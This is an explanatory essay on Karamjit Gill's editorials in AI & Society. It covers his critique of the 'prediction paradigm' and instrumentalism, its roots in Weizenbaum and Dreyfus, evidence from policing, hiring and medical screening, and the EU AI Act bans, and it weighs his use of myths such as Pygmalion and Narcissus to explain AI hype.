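# Karamjit S. Gill's editorials on AI hype, instrumentalism and the prediction paradigm

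## Who is Karamjit Gill, and what kind of texts are these editorials?

Karamjit S. Gill is professor emeritus at the University of Brighton and the long-time editor of *AI & Society*, an academic journal about artificial intelligence and its effects on people and institutions. Gill also writes many of the editorials that open its issues, and since 2016 has used them to repeatedly criticise how companies, researchers and governments promote and use AI. Gill's main complaint is that automated prediction of people's behaviour, which Gill calls the "prediction paradigm", is replacing human judgement. The editorials also use old myths to interpret AI hype, and express considerable doubts about superintelligence and machines with built-in ethics.

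Most of these arguments are older than the current AI boom. Gill and a circle of British and European colleagues were making similar ones in the 1980s about very different machines.

### From a Brighton conference to a journal

In 1983 Gill organised the first international AI For Society conference, at what is now the University of Brighton. The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett chaired it, and the speakers included Margaret Boden and Alan Bundy, two pioneers of AI research in Britain. Gill (2025) gives this account in *The end AI innocence*, a tribute to Richard Ennals, who also spoke at the conference. Ennals worked at Imperial College and in the directorate of Alvey, the British government's advanced computing programme.

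Ennals's proposal for a Strategic Health Initiative shows roughly what the circle meant by "socially useful" AI. It would have turned advanced computing towards health care, and was a response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme known as Star Wars that the United States was then planning. Ennals argued for it partly on the grounds that researchers prefer projects they believe in and that nobody can simply hire their brains for any purpose.

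The journal grew out of these conferences and a visit to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. In *From judgment to calculation*, Gill (2019) recalls that during the visit the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum encouraged the idea of a journal on knowledge and society and walked him over to the Media Lab to meet the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Weizenbaum later spoke up for the project among American colleagues, and he and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both joined the founding advisory board. Gill also recalls that the launch was meant as an academic reply to the claim, then current in British politics, that there is no such thing as society, only individuals.

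Sources disagree about when the journal began. Gill (2020), in *Prediction paradigm*, gives 1986, the online encyclopedia entry *AI & Society* gives 1987, and the 2025 tribute gives both dates. The founders probably set the journal up in 1986 and published the first volume in 1987. Cooley (2007), in *From judgment to calculation*, cites a 1988 article from the second volume, which would put the first in 1987.

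Gill says the journal has changed its subject roughly once a decade. In the 1980s it dealt with machine intelligence, and in the 1990s with human-centred systems, meaning technology designed to fit its users' skills. Around 2000 it moved to knowledge, culture and communication. In 2020 Gill set it the challenge of responding to the prediction paradigm and the companies that profit from it.

A March 2026 copy of the encyclopedia entry still lists Gill as editor-in-chief, though other people now share the work. The journal also has a section for other people's opinions, called Curmudgeon Corner. The Queensland University of Technology's *Announcement* of Marcus Foth's appointment as associate editor describes the section as a space for informed critiques and op-eds that look past trends and hype. Foth works on it with Xin Wei Sha.

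### The ideas the editorials take for granted

Gill rarely stops to explain the older books behind the editorials, and a newcomer can easily miss how much rests on them.

The most important is Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning a user's typed statements into questions. According to Bo Göranzon, whose account Gill relays, Weizenbaum wanted to make people more aware of the limits of computers. But some psychiatrists were delighted with the program because they thought one computer could deal with several hundred patients an hour, which would shorten waiting lists. That prospect is attractive only to someone who already thinks of a therapist as an information processor applying decision rules.

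Weizenbaum called the underlying habit of mind instrumental reason, which means reasoning only about efficient means to a given end, without asking whether the end is good. In the ELIZA episode, the end was a shorter queue, and this reasoning left out the question of what a distressed person needs from another person. Gill uses a related word, instrumentalism, for this way of reasoning once it becomes a business and research culture that treats people as material for calculation.

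It goes with a contrast between judgement and calculation. Calculating means working out an answer by rule, while judging means deciding in the light of experience and values. In an article that Gill summarises, Mihai Nadin points out that Weizenbaum did not think AI was impossible. On this view, computers could make decisions, but only people could choose, because computers have no wisdom or compassion. Gill also lists Weizenbaum's reasons for doubting that a computer could ever hold all that people know. Some knowledge is bodily, some is acquired only through being treated as a human being by other human beings, and any description in symbols leaves out something that matters for some human purpose.

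Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar view through philosophy. *What Computers Can't Do*, first published in 1972, attacked the AI of its day, which tried to reproduce thinking with explicit symbols and rules. Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly do not work that way. In the model of skill he developed with Stuart Dreyfus, beginners apply rules regardless of context, while experts respond directly to the situation without relying on rules. On this model, a program that only follows rules would always work like a beginner, however fast it ran.

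Several of this argument's serious critics appear in Gill's own memorial issue for Dreyfus and Weizenbaum. Massimo Negrotti objects that the model leaves intuition unexplained. Intuition might be a quick, unconscious use of rules that the expert learned long ago, which would make the gap between expert and machine look much less like a difference in kind. The sociologist Harry Collins agrees with Dreyfus that computers lack something, but he thinks they lack a place in a society and its language rather than a body. Nadin notes that Dreyfus was wrong to think speech recognition impossible.

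Gill applies an argument about rule-following programs to current systems, even though these learn from examples and nobody has written down rules for much of what they do. He reasons that more data and faster processors only produce more calculation, whereas judgement means finding coherence among conflicting possibilities and grows out of professional and social practice. This is mainly a claim about what judgement is, and we can't tell from it alone which tasks a machine will fail at.

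Dreyfus's experts have tacit knowledge that the rule-book lacks, meaning skill and understanding that people cannot fully put into words or rules. Gill's circle encountered this as a practical problem before a philosophical one. In the 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by questioning specialists and turning their answers into a program. In Gill's retelling, Ennals recalled the hope that one precise language could capture an expert's knowledge and make the expert's presence unnecessary. Engineers could program explicit knowledge well enough, but mostly not tacit knowledge.

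An example from a hospital ward shows the difference. Suppose a risk score adds up points for a patient's pulse, breathing rate, temperature and blood pressure, and staff call a doctor when the total passes a threshold. This is calculation, and it is useful because fatigue doesn't affect it and the same readings always give the same score. Now suppose the score is low, but a nurse who has looked after the patient for three nights thinks something is wrong. The patient is quieter than yesterday and has stopped complaining about the food. The nurse may not be able to say exactly why this is worrying, but calls the doctor anyway. Later the same nurse may decide not to wake a dying patient for another set of readings, a decision that depends on what the readings are for.

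Nursing is a standard case in this literature. Rousse and Scapini, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, cite Patricia Benner's 1984 study of clinical nurses as a detailed description of how expert intuition develops. They add that the Dreyfus account is one of several models of expertise and that other researchers have challenged it.

The remaining two sources are engineers who were interested in what to build. Mike Cooley's *Architect or Bee?* warned that automation was draining skill and knowledge out of work. In 1976, Cooley and other shop stewards at the British arms manufacturer Lucas Aerospace responded to threatened job cuts with a plan for about 150 socially useful products the workforce could make instead. Cooley later directed technology networks with the same purpose at the Greater London Enterprise Board. The 2007 article already mentioned shares its main title with Gill's 2019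 editorial, and the phrase goes back to Weizenbaum.

Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer, wrote *Machines with a Purpose* (1990). Gill credits him with the idea of designing machines so that tacit and objective knowledge grow together and the machine extends a worker's skill rather than replacing it. Gill's concept of human–machine symbiosis grew out of this idea. Gill takes a matching view of history from Cooley, who said that the future "has yet to be built by humans" and does not already exist like an undiscovered coastline. Gill contrasts this view with technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path and society can only adapt.

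### How to read one of these editorials

The 2020 editorial (pages 509–517) has a typical structure. Gill makes an argument about prediction for a little over four pages, then summarises 17 of the issue's articles from partway down page 513 to page 516. A closing paragraph on the journal's history and duties comes before the references.

Even the opening argument consists largely of other people's views. Gill takes the case against crime prediction from the Coalition for Critical Technology, the warning about biometric surveillance from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the account of Silicon Valley from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and much of the discussion of machine morality from the computer scientist Luis Moniz Pereira. His sources vary in authority. On a set of training images that MIT withdrew because of racist and misogynistic labels, he cites both a research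 paper and a *Daily Mail* story. The editorials are opinion pieces by a well-read editor and contain no method or new data, so their factual claims are only as reliable as the sources he uses.

Gill paraphrases so much that it is hard to tell who holds which view. In the second half of an editorial it is usually clear, because the views in the articles often conflict with Gill's own. The 2020 summaries include a survey by Theo Araujo and colleagues, who found the Dutch public fairly optimistic about automated decisions, and an article that likens AI in corporate finance to the human nervous system. In 2025 Gill summarises, without objecting, a philosopher's case that domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad, which should not be quoted as Gill's opinion. Similarly, in a 2024 editorial Gill passes on an article's suggestion that people who want transparency from AI should compare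 it with highly trained experts rather than ordinary human reasoners.

The opening arguments need more care, because it is harder there to separate Gill's views from those of the people he discusses. In 2019 Gill attributes to Weizenbaum's 1976 book a remark about people who believe that machines are outsmarting humans because they beat human Go players. The thought may be Weizenbaum's, but Gill must have added the example, since no program came near a strong Go player until decades after 1976, and the victory over the champion Lee Sedol came in 2016. The 2025 tribute is even harder to untangle, because most of it restates Ennals, often with "we" as the subject, and a reader cannot always tell whether "we" means Ennals, Gill or the journal.

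The passages that are most clearly Gill's own are those he attributes to no one else. One is the claim in the 2020 editorial that the 1980s problem of "judgment to calculation" has become one of "Human to Calculation" in the 2020s.

The main editorials of the period include:

- 2016: *Artificial super intelligence: beyond rhetoric*, on forecasts of machines that far surpass people.
- 2018: *Artificial intelligence* (2018), with the subtitle "looking though the Pygmalion Lens" (the spelling is the journal's), on makers who fall in love with what they have made.
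- March 2019: *From judgment to calculation*, the memorial to Dreyfus and Weizenbaum.
- August 2020: *Prediction paradigm: the human price of instrumentalism*.
- 2023: *Seeing beyond the lens of Platonic Embodiment*.
- February 2024: *Eliza! A reckoning with Cartesian magic*, which takes its title from Weizenbaum's program.
- February 2025: *The end AI innocence: genie is out of the bottle*, the tribute to Ennals.

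Gill's editorials have tended to get shorter. The 2019 memorial is eleven pages long and the 2025 tribute to Ennals is five. The 2024 piece is three pages long, according to *AI & Society, Volume 39* (2024), a listing in the computer science bibliography dblp. Other writers have also opened some issues. In dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 40* (2025), the first piece is by Stephen Cowley in January, Jan Söffner in April and Rasmus Gahrn-Andersen in June, and the March issue opens with a research article. So as of June 2025, the tribute to Ennals was Gill's latest editorial.

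## What is the prediction paradigm, and what does Gill say it costs people?

"Prediction paradigm" is Gill's name for treating data-driven prediction of people's behaviour as the natural way to run services, firms and governments. Gill's editorial with that title came out in August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Australia had launched a contact-tracing app, and Zegami, an Oxford company, was offering software to predict from chest X-rays how coronavirus patients would fare. Gill groups these products with facial recognition, surveillance drones and predictive policing, which uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Gill says the sellers all make much the same claim, that the technology is coming anyway and will keep people safe and healthy.

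Following Luis Moniz Pereira, Gill accepts that people have always lived with predictions, and doesn't object to all of them. Gill worries that people are now so in awe of the machine that they give it power over human behaviour without social, legal or moral limits.

### How biased records confirm themselves

Police records show where officers went and whom they stopped, as well as where crime took place, and a program trained on them learns both. If the police follow its forecasts, they return to the same streets and make new arrests there, which become data for the next forecast. Gill takes this argument from the Coalition for Critical Technology, which campaigned in 2020 against crime-prediction research. Gill adds that people accept the results as objective because they look like a technical assessment.

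Gill gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows when the loop does harm. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police send 60% of their patrols to district A and 40% to district B. If officers record only the crime they see, recorded crime also splits 60:40. The police then use each year's records to allocate the next year's patrols.

| Rule for allocating patrols (A:B) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
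|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded crime | 60:40 | 60:40 | 60:40 | 60:40 |
| In proportion to the square of recorded crime | 60:40 | 69:31 | 83.5:16.5 | 96:4 |

Under the proportional rule, the original error stays the same size, so every year the records seem to confirm that A has 50% more crime than B. The squared rule represents any policy that concentrates patrols on the places that look worst. In year 2 it splits patrols 60² to 40², or about 69 to 31, and by year 4 almost all the patrols are in A. Gill, following the Coalition, says that crime prediction both reproduces and amplifies discrimination. In this example both rules reproduce the error, but only the squared rule amplifies it.

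The example also assumes that all recorded crime comes from patrols. Suppose instead that half came from victims' phone calls, which would split 50:50 because the districts are equally dangerous. Recorded crime in year 1 would then be 55:45, and under the proportional rule the gap in patrols would halve every year. So the loop is probably a bigger danger for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, than for burglary, which victims often report.

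In one health care case, biased records skewed a real system's selection of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an audit of a commercial program that picked out American patients who needed extra care. The program used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spends less on equally ill Black patients, the program passed over many of them. When the auditors replaced spending with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the proportion of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Gill argues, again following the Coalition, that technical criteria alone can't reveal such problems. The case supports this, since the program was accurate at the task its makers had set. But the proposed repair was also partly technical, since it changed what the program predicted.

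A similar loop can occur in hiring. In *Prophecy*, a podcast conversation, Oxford researchers Véliz and Green (2026) discuss what happens when many employers use much the same algorithm or the same data. If one company's software rates an applicant as unemployable, the others' probably will too. The applicant then finds no job, and the company can cite this as proof that the rating was right.

### From predicting behaviour to changing it

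Gill's account of the technology companies comes from Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School. Zuboff (2019), in the article *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, dates the turning point to 2001, when investors were pressing Google for revenue after the dot-com crash. Google already used search records to improve its search engine, and it began using them to match advertisements to users as well. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for the data a company holds beyond what it needs to improve its service. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

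Better predictions needed more data, and then more intimate data, such as tone of voice, posture and signs of emotion. Eventually, Zuboff argues, companies realised that the surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it. They had begun by automating the flow of information about people, and now wanted "to automate us". Zuboff's examples include a "buy" button that appears on a runner's phone just as the endorphins rise at the end of a run, and a car engine that shuts down when an insurance payment is late.

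Gill repeats this account and emphasises emotion. Gill says companies have automated people's outward behaviour and now want to automate their inner lives through "emotion AI", treating the body as one more object of profit calculation. People come to see the technology as inevitable and depend on it, and they feel helpless when a computer's decision goes against them.

Gill sometimes conflates his "instrumentalism" with Zuboff's "instrumentarianism". Zuboff's term refers to the power companies exercise when they use networked devices to monitor and modify behaviour for profit. Zuboff contrasts this with totalitarian power, whose holders used violence and cared what people believed. Companies with instrumentarian power don't care what people believe as long as their behaviour is profitable. Gill's term refers to a way of thinking, Weizenbaum's instrumental reason, that has grown into a business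 and research culture. A hospital manager who cares only about the length of the queue thinks this way but has nothing like Google's power.

Zuboff blames an economic system, which legislatures can regulate or even outlaw, and insists that digital technology could exist without it. Gill agrees about the profit motive but also blames researchers, who were perhaps so content with technical progress that they unwittingly gave the companies cover. Gill also qualifies Zuboff's claim that the threat caught everyone off guard because past experience offered no guide. Weizenbaum, Cooley and others had been giving warnings since the 1970s, and Gill wonders why nobody listened. One reason Gill suggests, drawing on Zuboff, is that technology companies provided the quick, personal services that people wanted and public institutions couldn't offer.

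Gill also objects to prediction used for good purposes. A company called Humu analyses data about its clients' staff and emails them small suggestions, some of them meant to make workplaces fairer. Gill quotes the behavioural economist Iris Bohnet, who says the outcome is the same whatever reasons people give themselves for the behaviour. Gill sees this as another example of the prediction paradigm, and seems to object that nobody has persuaded the employee of anything and that the employee's own reasons no longer matter. That is a real loss, but Gill doesn't weigh it against the benefit to colleagues who are treated more fairly.

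### From "judgement to calculation" to "human to calculation"

Gill only briefly distinguishes the "judgment to calculation" of the 1980s from the "Human to Calculation" of the 2020s, saying that the danger was once the exclusion of the social and is now the exclusion of the human itself.

Lending illustrates the difference. In the 1980s version, a bank replaces the manager's judgement of an applicant with a score. The applicant knows about the decision and can ask the manager to explain or overrule it. In the 2020s version, a lender's software uses phone data to predict when a customer will be short of money, sends an offer at that hour and adjusts the wording until the customer accepts. The customer has no refusal to appeal and may not know that a prediction was involved.

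This loss of standing is the main "human price" in the editorial's subtitle. Gill argues that when companies automate interventions in people's behaviour, they shut out the people who would otherwise say where the ethical limits are and enforce them. Greater accuracy wouldn't solve this problem, since the better the lender's software predicts, the more effectively it excludes the customer. The complaint applies less to some predictions, such as those of a spam filter, which few people feel has taken away their say.

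### Prediction as a virus

Gill compares the spread of the prediction paradigm to COVID-19. The sociologist Bruno Latour had called the pandemic a catastrophe from within, and Gill says the same of prediction. In his account, it began inside academia, at research centres such as MIT and Stanford, then spread to Silicon Valley and from there to the world. Ethical limits may have restrained it in the universities, but nothing did in Silicon Valley. He argues that, like the virus, it will not come under control without human intervention.

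Gill (2022) returns to the virus comparison in June 2022, in *Transformational AI*. He notes that societies fought COVID-19 with masks, vaccines, public money and rules, and asks whether a similar effort could limit prediction in government. Otherwise, he writes, "Big-Tech would have us live with this AI virus", as people were learning to live with new variants. He is also harsher on universities than before, because he thinks the AI virus, unlike a natural one that may be nobody's fault, came from academics who should have been alert to their responsibilities.

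By 2022 Gill was more concerned with public institutions. Gill draws on Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council, who says that courts, police, insurers and health services adopt predictive tools in the name of "objectivity". Nowotny's *In AI We Trust* (2021) explains that people often don't question predictions because they are presented as mathematics and so seem scientifically objective. If people then act on a prediction, they may make it come true. Gill adds that the claim of neutrality is unconvincing when surveillance reinforces existing prejudice.

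The virus story is too narrow as history. In 1928, decades before MIT or Stanford did any AI research, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois to score prisoners' chances of staying out of trouble. Zuboff also differs from Gill in saying that Google invented the commercial system. The 2020 editorial itself gives reason to doubt that universities kept prediction within ethical limits, because it discusses the offensively labelled training images that MIT withdrew.

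The parole example helps Gill in one way. If officials were reducing prisoners to scores before they had computers, the habit of mind doesn't depend on the machine, which was Weizenbaum's point. But the metaphor of infection makes this harder to see. Unlike someone who catches a virus, a police force or hospital chooses to buy a predictive system and can cancel the contract. The metaphor comes close to the idea that technology follows its own path, which Gill rejects elsewhere.

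### Has prediction helped anyone?

In the 2020 editorial, Gill says that the prediction paradigm could neither foresee COVID-19 nor offer relief or diagnosis to people who had it. Nowotny disagrees with Gill's claim about foresight. Nobody knew when or where a pandemic would start, but experts using ordinary epidemiological models had long predicted that one would come. Governments failed to act on the warnings.

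Gill was largely right about diagnosis. In a 2021 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Michael Roberts and colleagues examined 62 studies of machine learning models that used chest scans to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. They found that none of the models was fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. But "no relief" is too strong. Nowotny notes that AI and other digital tools helped scientists sequence the virus in record time, and that deep learning helped them narrow a billion candidate drug molecules to a few thousand.

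These successes have little to do with predicting how people behave. Gill's term is imprecise, since its core meaning is the prediction of behaviour but Gill also applies it to software that reads X-rays. Nowotny separates the two more carefully. In a magazine essay of October 2021, Nowotny grants that algorithms already beat medical experts at some kinds of pattern recognition, but sees the danger in social life, where people change what they do because of a prediction.

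Breast screening is therefore a useful test. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI system decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two, and helped them detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both kinds of screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were a little rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but this difference could easily be due to chance. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

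So calculation took over part of a skilled professional's work and the screening got better. This refutes the claim, which Gill sometimes comes close to making, that automated prediction always makes a service worse. It mostly doesn't affect the argument about predicting behaviour, because a tumour doesn't react to a forecast, and doctors can check the forecast against what they later find. When every employer's software rejects a job applicant, nobody can independently check whether the prediction was right.

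Radiologists read every scan in the trial, and no group of women had AI screening without them. The trial therefore can't show how much the radiologists contributed, so it doesn't support the case for keeping a human judge. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) directly compares an AI system working alone with the first human reader, using almost 116,000 cases. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the human reader, but it also recalled more women for further tests, 6.5% against 5.5%.

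People also judge less well when they work with machines. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be, so the effect in hospitals is probably smaller. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the fall, but it is the closest evidence here for Gill's 2022 warning that automation weakens human judgement. These doctors had stayed in the loop throughout, so keeping a person there may not be enough to protect that judgement.

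A trial of diagnosis from written case descriptions is more of a problem for Gill's argument. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had it mostly failed to benefit from a tool that was more accurate than they were.

Gill's editorial also contains evidence that many people don't feel the loss it describes. In a Dutch survey by Theo Araujo and colleagues, the public was generally optimistic and, though it saw risks in automated decisions, did not regard human decision-makers as irreplaceable. The researchers caution that holding a general opinion is different from accepting a decision about oneself, and warn governments against treating the survey as permission. Gill reports these findings without responding to them. If one explains them by saying that people have simply absorbed the belief that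 the technology is inevitable, no survey result could count against Gill.

### What European law now forbids

Gill asked in 2020 for social and legal constraints on prediction, and the European Union has since introduced some. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act has since February 2025 prohibited, among other practices, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime and using emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. Anyone who breaks such a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an annotated online text of the prohibitions.

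Both bans are narrow. A European Commission summary of the Act's scope says the first covers individual predictive policing based "solely on profiling people". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says it does not outlaw crime forecasting in general. A police force could probably still use records to divide patrols between two districts, because it would be assessing places, not individuals. The ban on emotion recognition has exceptions for medical and safety uses, and it doesn't cover shops or advertising, where the companies Zuboff writes about make much of their money.

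Both bans still apply in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept them and added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. But as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the regulation also postponed the duties for many "high-risk" systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The high-risk category includes many tools for hiring, education and policing. The postponed duties include human oversight, so the part of the Act closest to Gill's demand for human judgement is not yet in effect.

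### Another book on the "prediction paradigm"

The sociologist Mona Sloane's book *Predicted*, published in May 2026, uses Gill's phrase as the title of its first chapter, according to the contents list on University of California Press's page for the book. Some of her argument is also close to Gill's. Sloane (2026), in *"Predicted" Author Mona Sloane on AI's Vision for Society*, says that AI puts calculating probabilities ahead of other forms of judgement in education, health and work.

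Sloane disagrees with Gill and Zuboff mainly over surveillance and profit, which are central for both of them. In *A dangerous proposition*, an extract from the book, Sloane calls a diagnosis that stops there "myopic". Sloane sees AI as something that people do together as part of ordinary life, and thinks its greatest danger is that they come to treat the future as a single line that follows from the past. Sloane introduces the phrase "prediction paradigm" with "I call this" in both the extract and the September article, and neither mentions Gill, who had used it in a title six years earlier. The phrase is ordinary enough that Sloane may well have arrived at it independently.

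## Why does Gill explain AI hype through myths such as Pygmalion?

About seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gill (2023) asked in *Seeing beyond the lens of Platonic Embodiment* why AI was causing a "cultural crisis" when it promised so much for medicine, farming and education. Gill mentions weak regulation and inadequate ethics as possible causes, but spends longer on the culture of the technology industry. Several of the editorials since 2018 similarly explain hype as a cultural habit in which people build a machine, fall in love with it and then defer to it. This idea draws heavily on Weizenbaum. In the 2020 editorial on prediction, Gill summarizes Weizenbaum's warning about people revering the machine so much that they ignore or misrepresent their own purposes.

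Gill probably turns to myths because AI hype involves infatuation as well as false claims about what AI can do. A critic could answer the false claims with test results, but infatuation is harder to refute, and many old stories describe it.

### Pygmalion and the women he rejected

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the sculptor Pygmalion, disgusted by the women around him, carves a woman out of ivory and falls in love with her. He begs Venus for help, and the goddess brings the statue to life.

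Gill applied the Pygmalion story to AI in the 2018 editorial *Artificial intelligence*. Looking through the "Pygmalion lens" means seeing the makers of AI as people in love with their own work. Such people can exaggerate without lying, because they believe what they say.

Hilton (1991) had earlier taken the myth as a warning against confusing surface mimicry with depth. His chapter, *Theatricality and technology*, in a book co-edited by Bo Göranzon, compares AI to theatre, where a simulation works only with the help of the audience's imagination. It also discusses George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, in which Professor Higgins teaches the flower seller Eliza Doolittle to speak like a lady. Higgins assumes that because Eliza now talks like him, she also thinks like him. Hilton saw the same mistake in the expert systems of the time, whose engineers collected experts' words without the setting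 that gave them meaning.

The myth is an awkward warning because Pygmalion gets what he wants when Venus brings his statue to life. Richards (2026), in *We Built the Statue*, an opinion piece about AI, deals with this by saying that no goddess has intervened this time and that the statue only seems alive. But whether it only seems alive is disputed, and someone who thinks that AI systems really do understand could tell the same story and keep Ovid's ending.

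Pygmalion carves the statue because he has rejected real women, which is easy to overlook when the story is applied to engineers and machines. Erscoi, Kleinherenbrink and Guest made this rejection central to their February 2023 preprint, *Pygmalion Displacement: When Humanising AI Dehumanises Women*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) applies the idea to image generators. It finds that popular "model adapters", small add-ons that make a generator produce a particular person or style, often reduce women to sexualised body parts. The people who make them often use pictures of real women without consent, creating artificial substitutes who can't refuse anything.

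In Gill's version of the story the maker only deceives himself, while in this version he also harms someone else. Gill's wider complaint that instrumentalism treats people as material fits this case well, and Gill's journal has covered the subject. The 2020 editorial summarises an article by Adams, who argues that presenting robots as female dehumanises real women. Adams objects to the idea that women are "mere machines" whose intelligence is only simulation. Critics of AI should be a little careful here, since people have wrongly said the same things about other people that Gill says about computers.

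Gill was fairly early in using the myth this way. According to *Experimental Narratives* (2023), scholars of literature and film had studied Pygmalion for decades but had only recently connected it with new technology. The myth has since become a standard reference, and Beguš (2025) devotes the introduction of *Artificial Humanities* to it.

### Narcissus and the frightened builders

Gill wrote the October 2020 editorial, *Strange affair of man with the machine*, after Mike Cooley's death, and opened it with a poem by Cooley. "Narcissus-like, we gaze into a pool of technology and see ourselves", Cooley wrote. In Greek myth, Narcissus falls in love with his own reflection, while Pygmalion falls in love with a statue he carved.

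Cooley's poem also extends the spell from the people who make devices to those who use them. Cooley writes that "we", meaning both groups, create devices "and then they create us", so that people who began as participants end up as victims. A music service, for example, learns from the songs a listener picks and offers more like them, and after a year it may have partly shaped the listener's taste. Gill doesn't conclude that people should give up the technology. A friend of Gill's who reviewed the editorial on an Athabasca University website says that it embraces technology as something that can make people wiser and more connected.

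By 2023, Gill was portraying AI's makers as afraid of their creation as well as in love with it. He quotes the columnist John Naughton, who described a technology industry "mesmerised by the technical challenges" of building something it believed might threaten humanity's existence, while it asked governments for regulation. The Pygmalion story doesn't explain why people would keep building something they fear, because Ovid's sculptor never thought his statue might kill him. Gill takes from Naughton the explanation that they are fascinated by the work.

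In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that made a similar complaint about Anthropic. It called the company "not a safe AI company" and said that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. There were more than 1,000 of them by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter *AISN #86*.

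Both complaints are about people who build what they warn against, but they explain it differently. Naughton and Gill describe a state of mind, while the 2026 statement describes a race and a withdrawn commitment. Outsiders can check only the race and the commitment. Managers who aren't mesmerised and see the danger clearly might still build the technology, because they expect rivals to build it anyway and would rather get there first. If so, ending the infatuation would change little, and the remedy would have to apply to all the competitors at once.

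Self-interest is another possible explanation. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a 22-word warning about the risks of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future*, in Tech Policy Press, points out that Altman had recently suggested European regulation might drive OpenAI out of Europe. The European rules dealt with present problems such as copyright, privacy and policing, which the article argues AI's promoters find harder to face than a speculative future. Emily M. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the selling of AI back to the field's beginning. John McCarthy and colleagues chose the phrase "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth partly to appeal to a funder and partly to set themselves apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

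Gill allows for this explanation. In 2020 he wrote that companies sell prediction under a "cloak of inevitability", which implies that someone created that appearance. One of the articles summarised in the tribute to Richard Ennals also compares generative AI to the California Gold Rush, in which the people who sold jeans and supplies did better than most of the miners. But the Pygmalion myth doesn't fit a seller who knows the claims are inflated. It suits sincere researchers better than marketing departments, and Gill doesn't say how much of the hype comes from each.

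### Eliza, Faust and the genie

Gill's first editorial of 2024 is titled *Eliza! A reckoning with Cartesian magic*. Weizenbaum named the ELIZA program after Eliza Doolittle in Shaw's *Pygmalion*, so the editorial returns to the Pygmalion story, but with more attention to the audience. ELIZA's users supplied the understanding themselves. Gill uses "Cartesian" to refer to the philosopher René Descartes's separation of mind from body. If a mind can be separated from a living body, it is easier to believe that a program could have one. The label is slightly unfair to Descartes, who argued that no machine could use words as people do.

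*Eliza and the artist* (Gill, 2024) continued the theme that April. Gill cites the actor Stephen Fry, who had in turn cited the songwriter Nick Cave's view that ChatGPT couldn't write a great song. Cave thinks songs come out of suffering, and ChatGPT "has been nowhere, it has endured nothing". Gill also draws on Ingold's view that people listen as they look around, with the whole body, so ears are not just instruments for playing back data.

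A month later, in *Machine theology or artificial sainthood!*, Gill (2024) warned of a "Faustian seduction" in which people trade their souls to the machine for whatever they desire. Gill had already described this bargain in 2023, with the devil getting the soul and people getting services that delight them. The soul seems to stand for the inner and outer life that companies turn into data. In this image, unlike the earlier ones, the services are good and people accept them willingly. But it makes customers sound better informed than they are. Faust knew what he was signing, whereas few people read an app's terms, and a company can infer things about users that the terms never mention.

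"Machine theology" comes from Mihai Nadin, who wrote of a "deterministic theology" of algorithms and a religion in which everything, including humankind, is an output of computation. The problem here is doctrine as well as feeling. Gill's example is the "digital clone", a chatbot that imitates a real person's personality and philosophy and passes on wisdom to disciples online. Gill calls these clones artificial saints and mocks the idea that they could remove human pain and ecstasy through contemplation.

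The genie in the title of the 2025 tribute comes from a two-page article Ennals wrote in 2016, long before ChatGPT. He was thinking of phones, online translation and search. In the 1980s, he recalled, people sometimes defined AI as the parts of computing that did not yet work properly. Researchers found out what didn't work by trying things in real settings, so they had to learn about those settings. Exploration gave way to exploitation when the technology moved from the laboratory to devices that billions of people use.

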